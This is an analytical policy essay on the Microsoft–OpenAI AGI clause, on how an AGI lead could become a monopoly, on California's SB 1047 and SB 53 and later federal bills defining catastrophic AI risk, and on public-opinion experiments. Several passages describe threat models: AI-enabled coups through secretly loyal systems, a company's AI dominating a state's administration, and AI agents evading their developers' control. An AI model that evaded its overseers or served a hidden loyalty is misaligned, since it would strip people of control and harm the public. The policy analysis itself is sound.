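Microsoft and OpenAI announced a compromise on 28 October 2025. Under the joint statement published by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself. The difference matters because a panel that only verifies cannot act until OpenAI declares AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI.

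That lowered the stakes but left a conflict of interest. OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to want a strict panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Altman and Nadella had also made clear in a joint podcast that they did not agree on a definition or a timeline.

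On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, they amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced, without mentioning AGI, that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. They are probably right, but the companies have not said so explicitly.

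| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
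| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | Through any cloud |

Vagueness explains part of this history. OpenAI and Microsoft knew the technology well and could afford any lawyer or scientist they wanted, yet they ended up preferring dates to a definition. Their interests explain at least as much. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and GeekWire reports that a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Microsoft wanted secure access, and Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, judged that it had got a good deal. Even with a perfectly clear definition of AGI, Microsoft would still have had reason to want the clause gone, and it might have been more anxious because the loss would have been easier to foresee.

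The companies could also drop the question because each could be paid to do so. Governments don't have that option, and legislators who write definitions of superintelligence into law can't replace them with a date, because the danger won't arrive on a set date such as 2032.

The rewriting also left everyone else worse off, because it loosened a provision that once kept AGI out of commercial hands. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* contains nothing about who decides when AGI has arrived or about keeping it out of Microsoft's licence. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them, but the only public substitute for the earlier provision is a mention of "appropriate safety guardrails" in the October 2025 statement.

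### How a lead could become a monopoly

The wider danger of monopolisation would begin with an ordinary lead, when one developer has a system a few months better than anyone else's.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that once AI systems are as competent as human AI researchers, progress will probably run away, because AI would then be speeding up AI research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point.

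Suppose two developers are six months apart and automated researchers make the work go five times faster. By the time the follower gets them, six months after the leader, the leader has done research that would previously have taken thirty months, so the gap in technology is five times as large. That gap widens if the speed-up keeps growing, but it may close again if good ideas become harder to find or the leader runs short of chips. Researchers disagree about which is more likely.

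Next, the leader turns better technology into power. A company could do this by automating labour. Aguirre puts the world's annual output at $100 trillion and thinks companies want a significant fraction of it. A state could use the same systems to design weapons or break into an enemy's networks. Either could lead to political power, for instance if a government came to rely on one company for its administration and defence.

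Finally, the others must be unable to reverse the advantage. I find this the hardest step to establish, because leads are usually temporary. Dominant companies lose their markets, and the American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted only four years. For an AGI lead to last, the leader would have to keep improving its AGI faster than rivals could copy it, or use its advantage to stop them from trying.

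### A company, a state or a small group

A dominant company would still be subject to courts, taxes and police, at least at first. Its government could regulate it, break it up or nationalise it. Aguirre worries that a handful of giant companies could absorb so much of economic and social life that they either take over governments or fall under the control of one, which would then hold the same monopoly.

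A dominant state has no government above it, so only other states could restrain it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, includes opposing views on whether AGI would let such a state ignore the others. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not cancel nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power in a single strike, an attacker would need a very complex plan to work the first time without a realistic test, while the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or cut its systems off from networks. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a monopoly on AGI would fall well short of world domination, though this may not reassure countries without nuclear weapons.

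In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to act earlier. They argue that a state which saw a competitor bidding for dominance in AI could sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat would deter states from making the bid. But the threat works only if both sides know what would trigger it. Otherwise a government might attack too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre, or wait for proof until it can no longer attack.

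A small group could also use AI to seize a state from within. Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse, but AI systems that did their work might not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a head of government, a general or a company executive seize power. The leader could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone could secretly build loyalty to one person into systems that a whole government or army then adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the takeover. Such a group needs an advantage only over its own society, so a coup could happen in a country well behind in the global AI race.

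### Why the decisive moment is hard to see

In all these cases, people might recognise the decisive moment only afterwards. In the example of the two developers, the gap opens inside a laboratory, through research that may not yet have reached any product. The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had a category for models meant only for internal use or research. Outsiders who judge a developer by what it sells would miss these models.

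The public evidence of monopolisation is ambiguous. GeekWire reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. That growth could reflect a coming monopoly or simply a popular product. Over the same years, OpenAI went from one computing provider to several, which looks more like a market opening up.

People also tend to see their own lead as protection against somebody else's. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft saw the deal as a way to catch up with a dominant rival, but a year later Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Aguirre thinks every company or country in the race believes it would be the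 best steward of the power it is after. Such beliefs can be sincere, which makes it harder to spot a bid for monopoly by asking people what they intend.

### Whether the wait is itself dangerous

The essays by Kreps and colleagues also differ on which period is the most dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks it is the period before AGI, if that period is long. States would not know their rivals' progress or plans, and could easily miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because it would give governments consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. She also expects AGI itself to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

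Miles Brundage takes nearly the opposite view in the same collection. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow from faulty products to catastrophic failures as AI improves. He forecasts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most of the economically valuable work that people do on computers. If he is right about the timing, racing faster would leave almost no time to write careful rules.

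Karl Mueller's essay partly supports Kreps, arguing that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, as Fearon thinks, a government that fears such a strike could still attack to prevent it. Better information would reduce that risk, but more speed alone would not.

Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely. States that fear sabotage have an obvious reason to hide their progress. Kreps also seems to assume that AGI's arrival would end the ambiguity. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gives reason to doubt this, because after years of partnership their chief executives still had no common view of what would count as AGI. Rival states would know far less about each other's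 systems, so the ambiguity could continue well after one of them had built a system that deserved to be called AGI.

### One project or many developers

Governments could try to end the race by merging the leading efforts into a single supervised project. The project would have no close rival, so it could stop for months to investigate a warning sign, and inspectors would have only one project to monitor. But whoever controlled it would control AGI. A coup would need to capture only one organisation, and citizens would have no competing system to turn to.

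With many developers, no single one could dictate terms, and a customer or country that distrusted one could use another. Each developer would also have a reason to release its system first. The more widely powerful systems spread, the more people could misuse them. Fearon considers this a bigger threat than war between great powers, because individuals and small groups might acquire biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

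An international project would divide control among governments only if each could see what the project was doing and stop it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another of the essays, explain why inspection is so difficult. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so a thorough inspector would learn a country's economic secrets along with its military ones. They propose a less ambitious arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Several developers would remain, but companies outside the cartel could be excluded from lucrative markets, which is one incentive to join. Andreessen suspected that licensing would produce something similar.

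Aguirre argues that nobody should build AGI, at least for now. He proposes hard caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system, and argues that governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. In principle, this deals with both dangers. But it would also give great power to whoever set the caps and granted exemptions, and a state that suspected a rival of cheating would face much the same uncertainty that worries Kreps.

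### Whether competition will take care of it

Perhaps monopoly needs no special remedy, because competition and the law already work against it. Even Aguirre, who fears concentration, lists six families of models from different companies that match typical people on a wide range of tasks. Willison described DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology ended through negotiation. Authorities can intervene when companies don't give way. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured, and a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

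The usual reply is that these checks are too slow and too narrow. The Google ruling came almost four years after the American government sued in October 2020, whereas the gap between the two imagined developers opened in six months. American competition law also generally allows a company to become dominant by making a better product, so a developer that pulled ahead because its AI did better research might break no law. Competition authorities also cannot break up another country's military programme.

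Diffusion also has limits, because rivals can study a product on sale but learn much less from a system its owner uses only in-house. I think the optimistic case describes today's market better. It is a weaker guide to what would happen once AI does most AI research, because competitors have so far caught up with one another while people still led most of that work.

Some precautions would help against both dangers. A government could require developers to report what their unreleased systems can do and how much of their research those systems carry out. Inspectors could then check the same reports for safety problems and for signs that one developer's lead is widening, without first deciding whether a system counts as AGI.

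## Writing catastrophic AI risk into law: California and after

A legislature that wants to prevent AI catastrophes has to define them in words that a court can apply when a company disputes them, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft could settle their argument about AGI by agreeing on dates. California's lawmakers wrote such a definition twice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and the second, SB 53, became law a year later. Members of Congress and the AI company Anthropic have since reused most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

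### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Under an early version, according to a California State Senate analysis, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as enabling someone to make a biological weapon. That is hard to establish because tests can reveal an ability more easily than they can prove that one is missing.

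In the version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the main term was "critical harm". A model had to cause or materially enable one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
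- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

"Mass casualties" had no numerical threshold, and the last item left the list open-ended, so developers could not have known in advance everything it covered.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without using one of the large models the bill covered. Readers disagreed about how much responsibility this removed from developers. The essay *My takes on SB 1047* argued that the test was whether people could get the information, not whether they already knew it, and that smaller AI models had already made nearly everything available. On that reading, the exclusion would have covered more each time someone released a better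 small model.

Before training began, a developer needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, not counting damages.

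Courts have long applied the word "unreasonable" to the conduct of doctors and drivers, though it is also vague. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. These factors would have given a judge some basis for a ruling without a settled theory of AI risk.

### The veto

SB 1047 passed the legislature despite its vagueness. The state Assembly approved it by 41 to 9 on 28 August 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and the state Senate approved it the next day. Hinton and Bengio backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Opponents were mostly concerned about cost and competition. SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* described objections that the bill would hold back start-ups and open-source projects even after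 amendments meant to reassure the industry. CalChamber (2024), a business lobby, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation".

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It selected them by size and cost, so it missed smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and it held large models to strict standards even when they performed basic tasks. He wanted rules that considered whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted them based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. And he worried about innovation in California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

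Newsom did not object to the definition of "critical harm", not even to its open-ended last item. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. One passage, however, supports the idea that vagueness mattered. In it, Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" from AI. Dangers that people can describe and document may be easier to regulate, though those bills may also have cost the largest developers less.

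TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener's complaint that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener had a point, since covering small models would have put more companies under the same duties.

### The expert group and SB 53

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto Newsom also announced he had enlisted leading figures in the field to advise the state. They included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford University. The resulting working group published its report in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, it recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. Lawmakers can adopt these ways of finding out about risks without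 first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to incorporate the findings.

Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" must be "foreseeable and material". It is a risk that a developer's model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in causing over $1 billion of "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

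- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition specifies the amount of harm and the pathways to it, which are two of the four parts of a full specification. It contains no date, and its only guide to probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material". The statute's drafters therefore didn't need to resolve the experts' long argument over when AGI will arrive.

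SB 53's definition was clearer than the old one and mostly narrower, though it was wider in counting cyberattacks on any target and adding evasion of control. The old definition might have treated information as publicly accessible if a small model could provide it. Under SB 53, information counts as publicly accessible only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, a term that covers general-purpose AI models of any size.

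The duties became much lighter at the same time.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Unlisted harms | Included if comparably severe | Not included |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden, but large developers must publish and follow their own safety framework |
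| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Civil penalty | For harmful violations, up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

The heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a version of the bill with annual audits from 2030, which the final law lacks. The legislature noted in the statute that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

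Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. Other companies' trade groups did not, and one opponent quoted by the Kiowa County Press called its reporting mandates "vague" and complained that the bill lacked measurable standards. Critics still called the legislation vague after numbers were added to the definition, but this time it became law despite the complaint.

### Three invented events

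SB 53 defines a risk rather than an event, so the test for any example event is whether a developer that could foresee it would have to treat it as a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 would cover a model that broke into a payment network on its own and stole $2 billion in a weekend. The theft would be a single incident with a loss above $1 billion, and the model would have carried out a cyberattack without human supervision.

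If a criminal gang instead directed the model at every step, the same theft would probably fall outside SB 53's definition. The model would have human supervision and wouldn't have evaded its user's control, and the law's list of weapons doesn't include cyber weapons. SB 1047 would have covered the theft if the payment network counted as critical infrastructure and the model either carried out the attack or gave the gang precise instructions.

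In the next example, the model steals $2 million from each of a thousand firms over a year, in separate thefts. The total is again $2 billion, but no single theft comes near the threshold, so SB 53 doesn't treat the risk as catastrophic. A prosecutor could argue that one model exploiting one flaw amounts to a single incident. The statute doesn't define "incident" on its own, so a court might agree. SB 1047 expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, so the single-incident condition removed one of the few ways either text could cover an accumulative catastrophe. Theft is still a crime, but the law doesn't require the developer to assess a thousand small thefts as one large danger.

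Finally, suppose a company's AI comes to run so much of a state's administration and policing that no elected government dares to act against the company. Nobody dies or loses property. The model does what its owners want, so it hasn't evaded anyone's control. SB 53 doesn't cover this, and it would also exclude a similar takeover by the federal government if the takeover was lawful. The open-ended item in SB 1047 might have covered the company's takeover, if a court had accepted that political domination is a grave harm to public safety and security.

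On the day SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that covers harms that are hard to count. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that the adverse incidents the Energy Department would study under the bill include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A court can count 50 casualties, but reasonable judges could disagree for years about whether competition has eroded and how much erosion is significant. SB 53 is precise partly because its drafters left out the harms that are hardest to count, including AGI monopolisation.

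### Other definitions

Most American proposals since 2025 stay close to SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, differed by requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This test is much stricter than foreseeability, since a 2% chance of disaster can be foreseeable but few people would call the disaster probable. By June 2026, New York's bill had become law, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft largely matched the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk.

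The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" without a casualty figure and includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. But it presumes that a general-purpose model falls in this category once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. It is harder for a company to dispute its own computing records than to dispute what harms society as a whole, so the Act can define the harm loosely and still have an exact test for who has to comply.

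The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53, but adds help with a cyber weapon to the listed pathways. The gang that directed its model at every step would therefore fall under the bill if that help was not publicly available. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order in cases of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to BillTrack50.

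The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but doesn't make clear how near the harm has to be. A risk can be present today even if the harm is ten years away, so on a literal reading, any model that poses a catastrophic risk now already poses an imminent one. A judge might decide that Congress must have meant something narrower.

The bill also treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Nobody has the numbers this standard requires. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It would meet the standard if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, because the expected loss would be $10 billion, but not if the chance were 3%, because the expected loss would be $30 billion. Expert estimates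 of the chance of AI catastrophe differ by far more than the gap between 1% and 3%.

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower still. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53 and four categories of risk: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. On 16 October 2026, the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was both foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

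| Law or proposal | Harm that counts | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | Certain deaths, serious injuries or major property damage | "Probable consequence" of the developer's activities, in the bill as of October 2025 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Significant effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, among others | Presumption for models above 10²⁵ operations |
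| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, "adverse AI incident" | Includes loss of control, threats to infrastructure and erosion of civil liberties or competition | Model above 10²⁶ operations |
| FRONTIER Act, "imminent catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | "Present or impending"; SB 53's pathways plus cyber weapons |
| Anthropic's draft of October 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent; biological weapon, cyberattack or evasion of control |

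Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that, under the bill, the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. SB 53 already uses the same casualty threshold to determine what a developer has to assess and report. A high threshold is more worrying in Anthropic's draft because it determines when the government may step in.

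Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge to stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order himself. This difference explains Bullock's verdict better than the casualty figure, which is identical in both. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, attacked the draft largely because it would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard. Politicians and companies now agree fairly well on what an AI catastrophe is, at least in American bills, but they still disagree about who should have the power to do what about it.

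Definitions based on computing power also go out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The American laws would then no longer cover it, though it would be no safer. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less computation and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Under SB 53, a state department recommends updates to the definitions every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Congress would have to approve any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

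### Acting before the evidence is in

Newsom wanted rules based on evidence but didn't want to wait for a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to protect anyone.

There are decent arguments for waiting. The law firm Baker Botts observed in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are also no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with biological and nuclear weapons. A rule written now could therefore make companies spend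 years on tests that measure the wrong thing.

Wiener's answer, quoted in Engadget, was that people have "a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen". Anthropic makes a similar case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, based on how fast AI is changing. It recalls that AI models could barely write code a few years ago, and reports that in 2026 one of its own models found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic has an interest in advertising what its models can do, but it was also asking for a law that could block them.

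Waiting for harm is also a slow way to learn about rare disasters. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. If the chance is 1% a year, the rule saves an expected $1 billion a year and breaks even. A legislator who believes the chance is 2% should vote for it, and one who believes it is 0.5% should vote against it. If they agree to wait ten years before deciding, the probability of ten years without a disaster is about 95% if the annual chance is 0.5%, and still about 82% if it is 2%. A decade without a disaster would therefore hardly change either legislator's mind, and a disaster would change both only after the $200 billion was lost.

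Near misses are a better source of evidence than disasters because they are more common. The expert group proposed making developers report what they know. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. These reports are a small burden and are useful to people on both sides of the argument.

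But the statute's definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would not count, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. CNA reports that agents did escape their developers' control in 2026. The proposed FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both loss of control and stolen weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that bill, notes that the government would then learn of many incidents but could still act only on large ones.

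SB 53 also leaves an important part of the definition to the companies. Each large developer writes a safety framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One developer could set a much stricter threshold than another, and both could comply. Some of the vagueness removed from the statute is therefore now in company documents, where voters are less likely to notice it.

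### Why one bill failed and the other passed

Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 can't explain why he vetoed it but signed SB 53. He criticised SB 1047 for regulating models by their size, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 also takes no more account than SB 1047 did of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting.

A clearer definition may have helped the bill pass. Replacing "mass casualties" with a number and deleting the open-ended item gave companies less reason to fear that a prosecutor would interpret the law broadly. But Wiener also removed the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits and most of the financial penalties, so nobody can credit the bill's passage to the clearer definition alone. The expert group had also given Newsom research to cite, and the technology had advanced for another year.

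The wider record suggests that the duties mattered more than the definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, reports that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The EU AI Act also supports this view, because the EU adopted binding duties with a vaguer definition of harm than California's. The best test would be a bill with a precise definition and heavy duties. The FRONTIER Act comes close, apart from its treatment of "imminent", so its progress through Congress should provide useful evidence.

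The influence of lobbying on the veto is harder to judge. Companies lobbied against SB 1047 partly because of what it would cost them, so the effects of lobbying and cost are hard to separate, and a governor who gives in to lobbyists is unlikely to say so in his veto message. On the available evidence, vagueness played a small part in the veto, less than the scope and cost of the bill's duties.

Vagueness may do more harm after a law passes. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a reportable "critical" incident still has no settled definition. The institute expects the same problem with OpenAI's proposed federal AI law, whose rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI hasn't defined.

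## Experiments on how the public reacts to dates and descriptions of AI risk

If voters discount AI catastrophe because it seems remote or abstract, a nearer date or a more concrete description should make them react more strongly. Researchers can test this by giving different texts to randomly chosen groups.

People may react by worrying about AI (concern), favouring a particular law (policy support), or being ready to sign a petition, give money or change their vote (willingness to act). Any of these can occur without the others. For example, someone may be terrified of AI but think no law would help, or may support safety tests despite feeling calm about AI, because the tests wouldn't inconvenience them.

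### Dates for losing a job

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about "transformative AI" that would cause job losses. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three forecasts, which gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the abstract in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a notice from Menon's university, UC Merced, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecast groups were more concerned about unemployment than the control group but had similar policy preferences.

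According to UC Merced's longer account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), experts in each text predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. Respondents then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would disappear, rated their confidence and their worry, and gave their views on several policies. The account describes people as slightly more anxious under shorter timelines, but it also reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The second statement fits the abstract better.

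ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* also reports that the 2060 forecast produced more worry about job losses within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. This is odd, because a forecast for 36 years away gives little reason to worry about the next ten. Menon and Zhang suspect that readers found the later date more credible, though they didn't test this. In March 2024, the 2026 forecast meant that AI might replace teachers and nurses in about two years, which many readers could doubt from what they saw at work. A nearer date may therefore make a warning more urgent but less believable.

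Some people may also have learned little from the dates, because a forecast of AGI in 2026 isn't news to someone who already expects it by then. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a survey in which the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect of the date, but it could have missed a very small one. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small.

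Menon and Zhang tested reactions to forecasts of automation rather than catastrophe. People know what unemployment is like, and governments have familiar ways to relieve it, whereas nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI. All three forecasts gave an exact year, so comparing them shows whether a nearer date changes people's reactions, but not whether a vague date does.

Timing can affect public support for policies outside AI. *Does Timing Matter?* describes an experiment in which people read about the financial strain on America's Social Security system and a solution with immediate, widespread costs. Support fell when the researchers told people the benefits would arrive later. The researchers think people's preference for earlier benefits explains less of this drop than one might expect. People also have reason to doubt a benefit that depends on politicians keeping a promise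 for decades. Voters could doubt the benefits of an AI safety law in the same way, even if they believed the warning behind it.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared kinds of danger instead of dates. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four randomly chosen messages. The respondent picked which message gave the most compelling reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a local representative, and which gave the least.

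Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk ranked last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because respondents can't rate everything highly. But it doesn't show how many people a message would persuade to act, because people who would sign every petition and people who would sign none both have to pick a favourite. Respondents also had no real petition to sign, so a message's success means only that they said they preferred it to others. Even the winning theme may produce little action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs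 but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of each theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people would have picked that theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. Better messages about extinction might also have raised the extinction theme's score.

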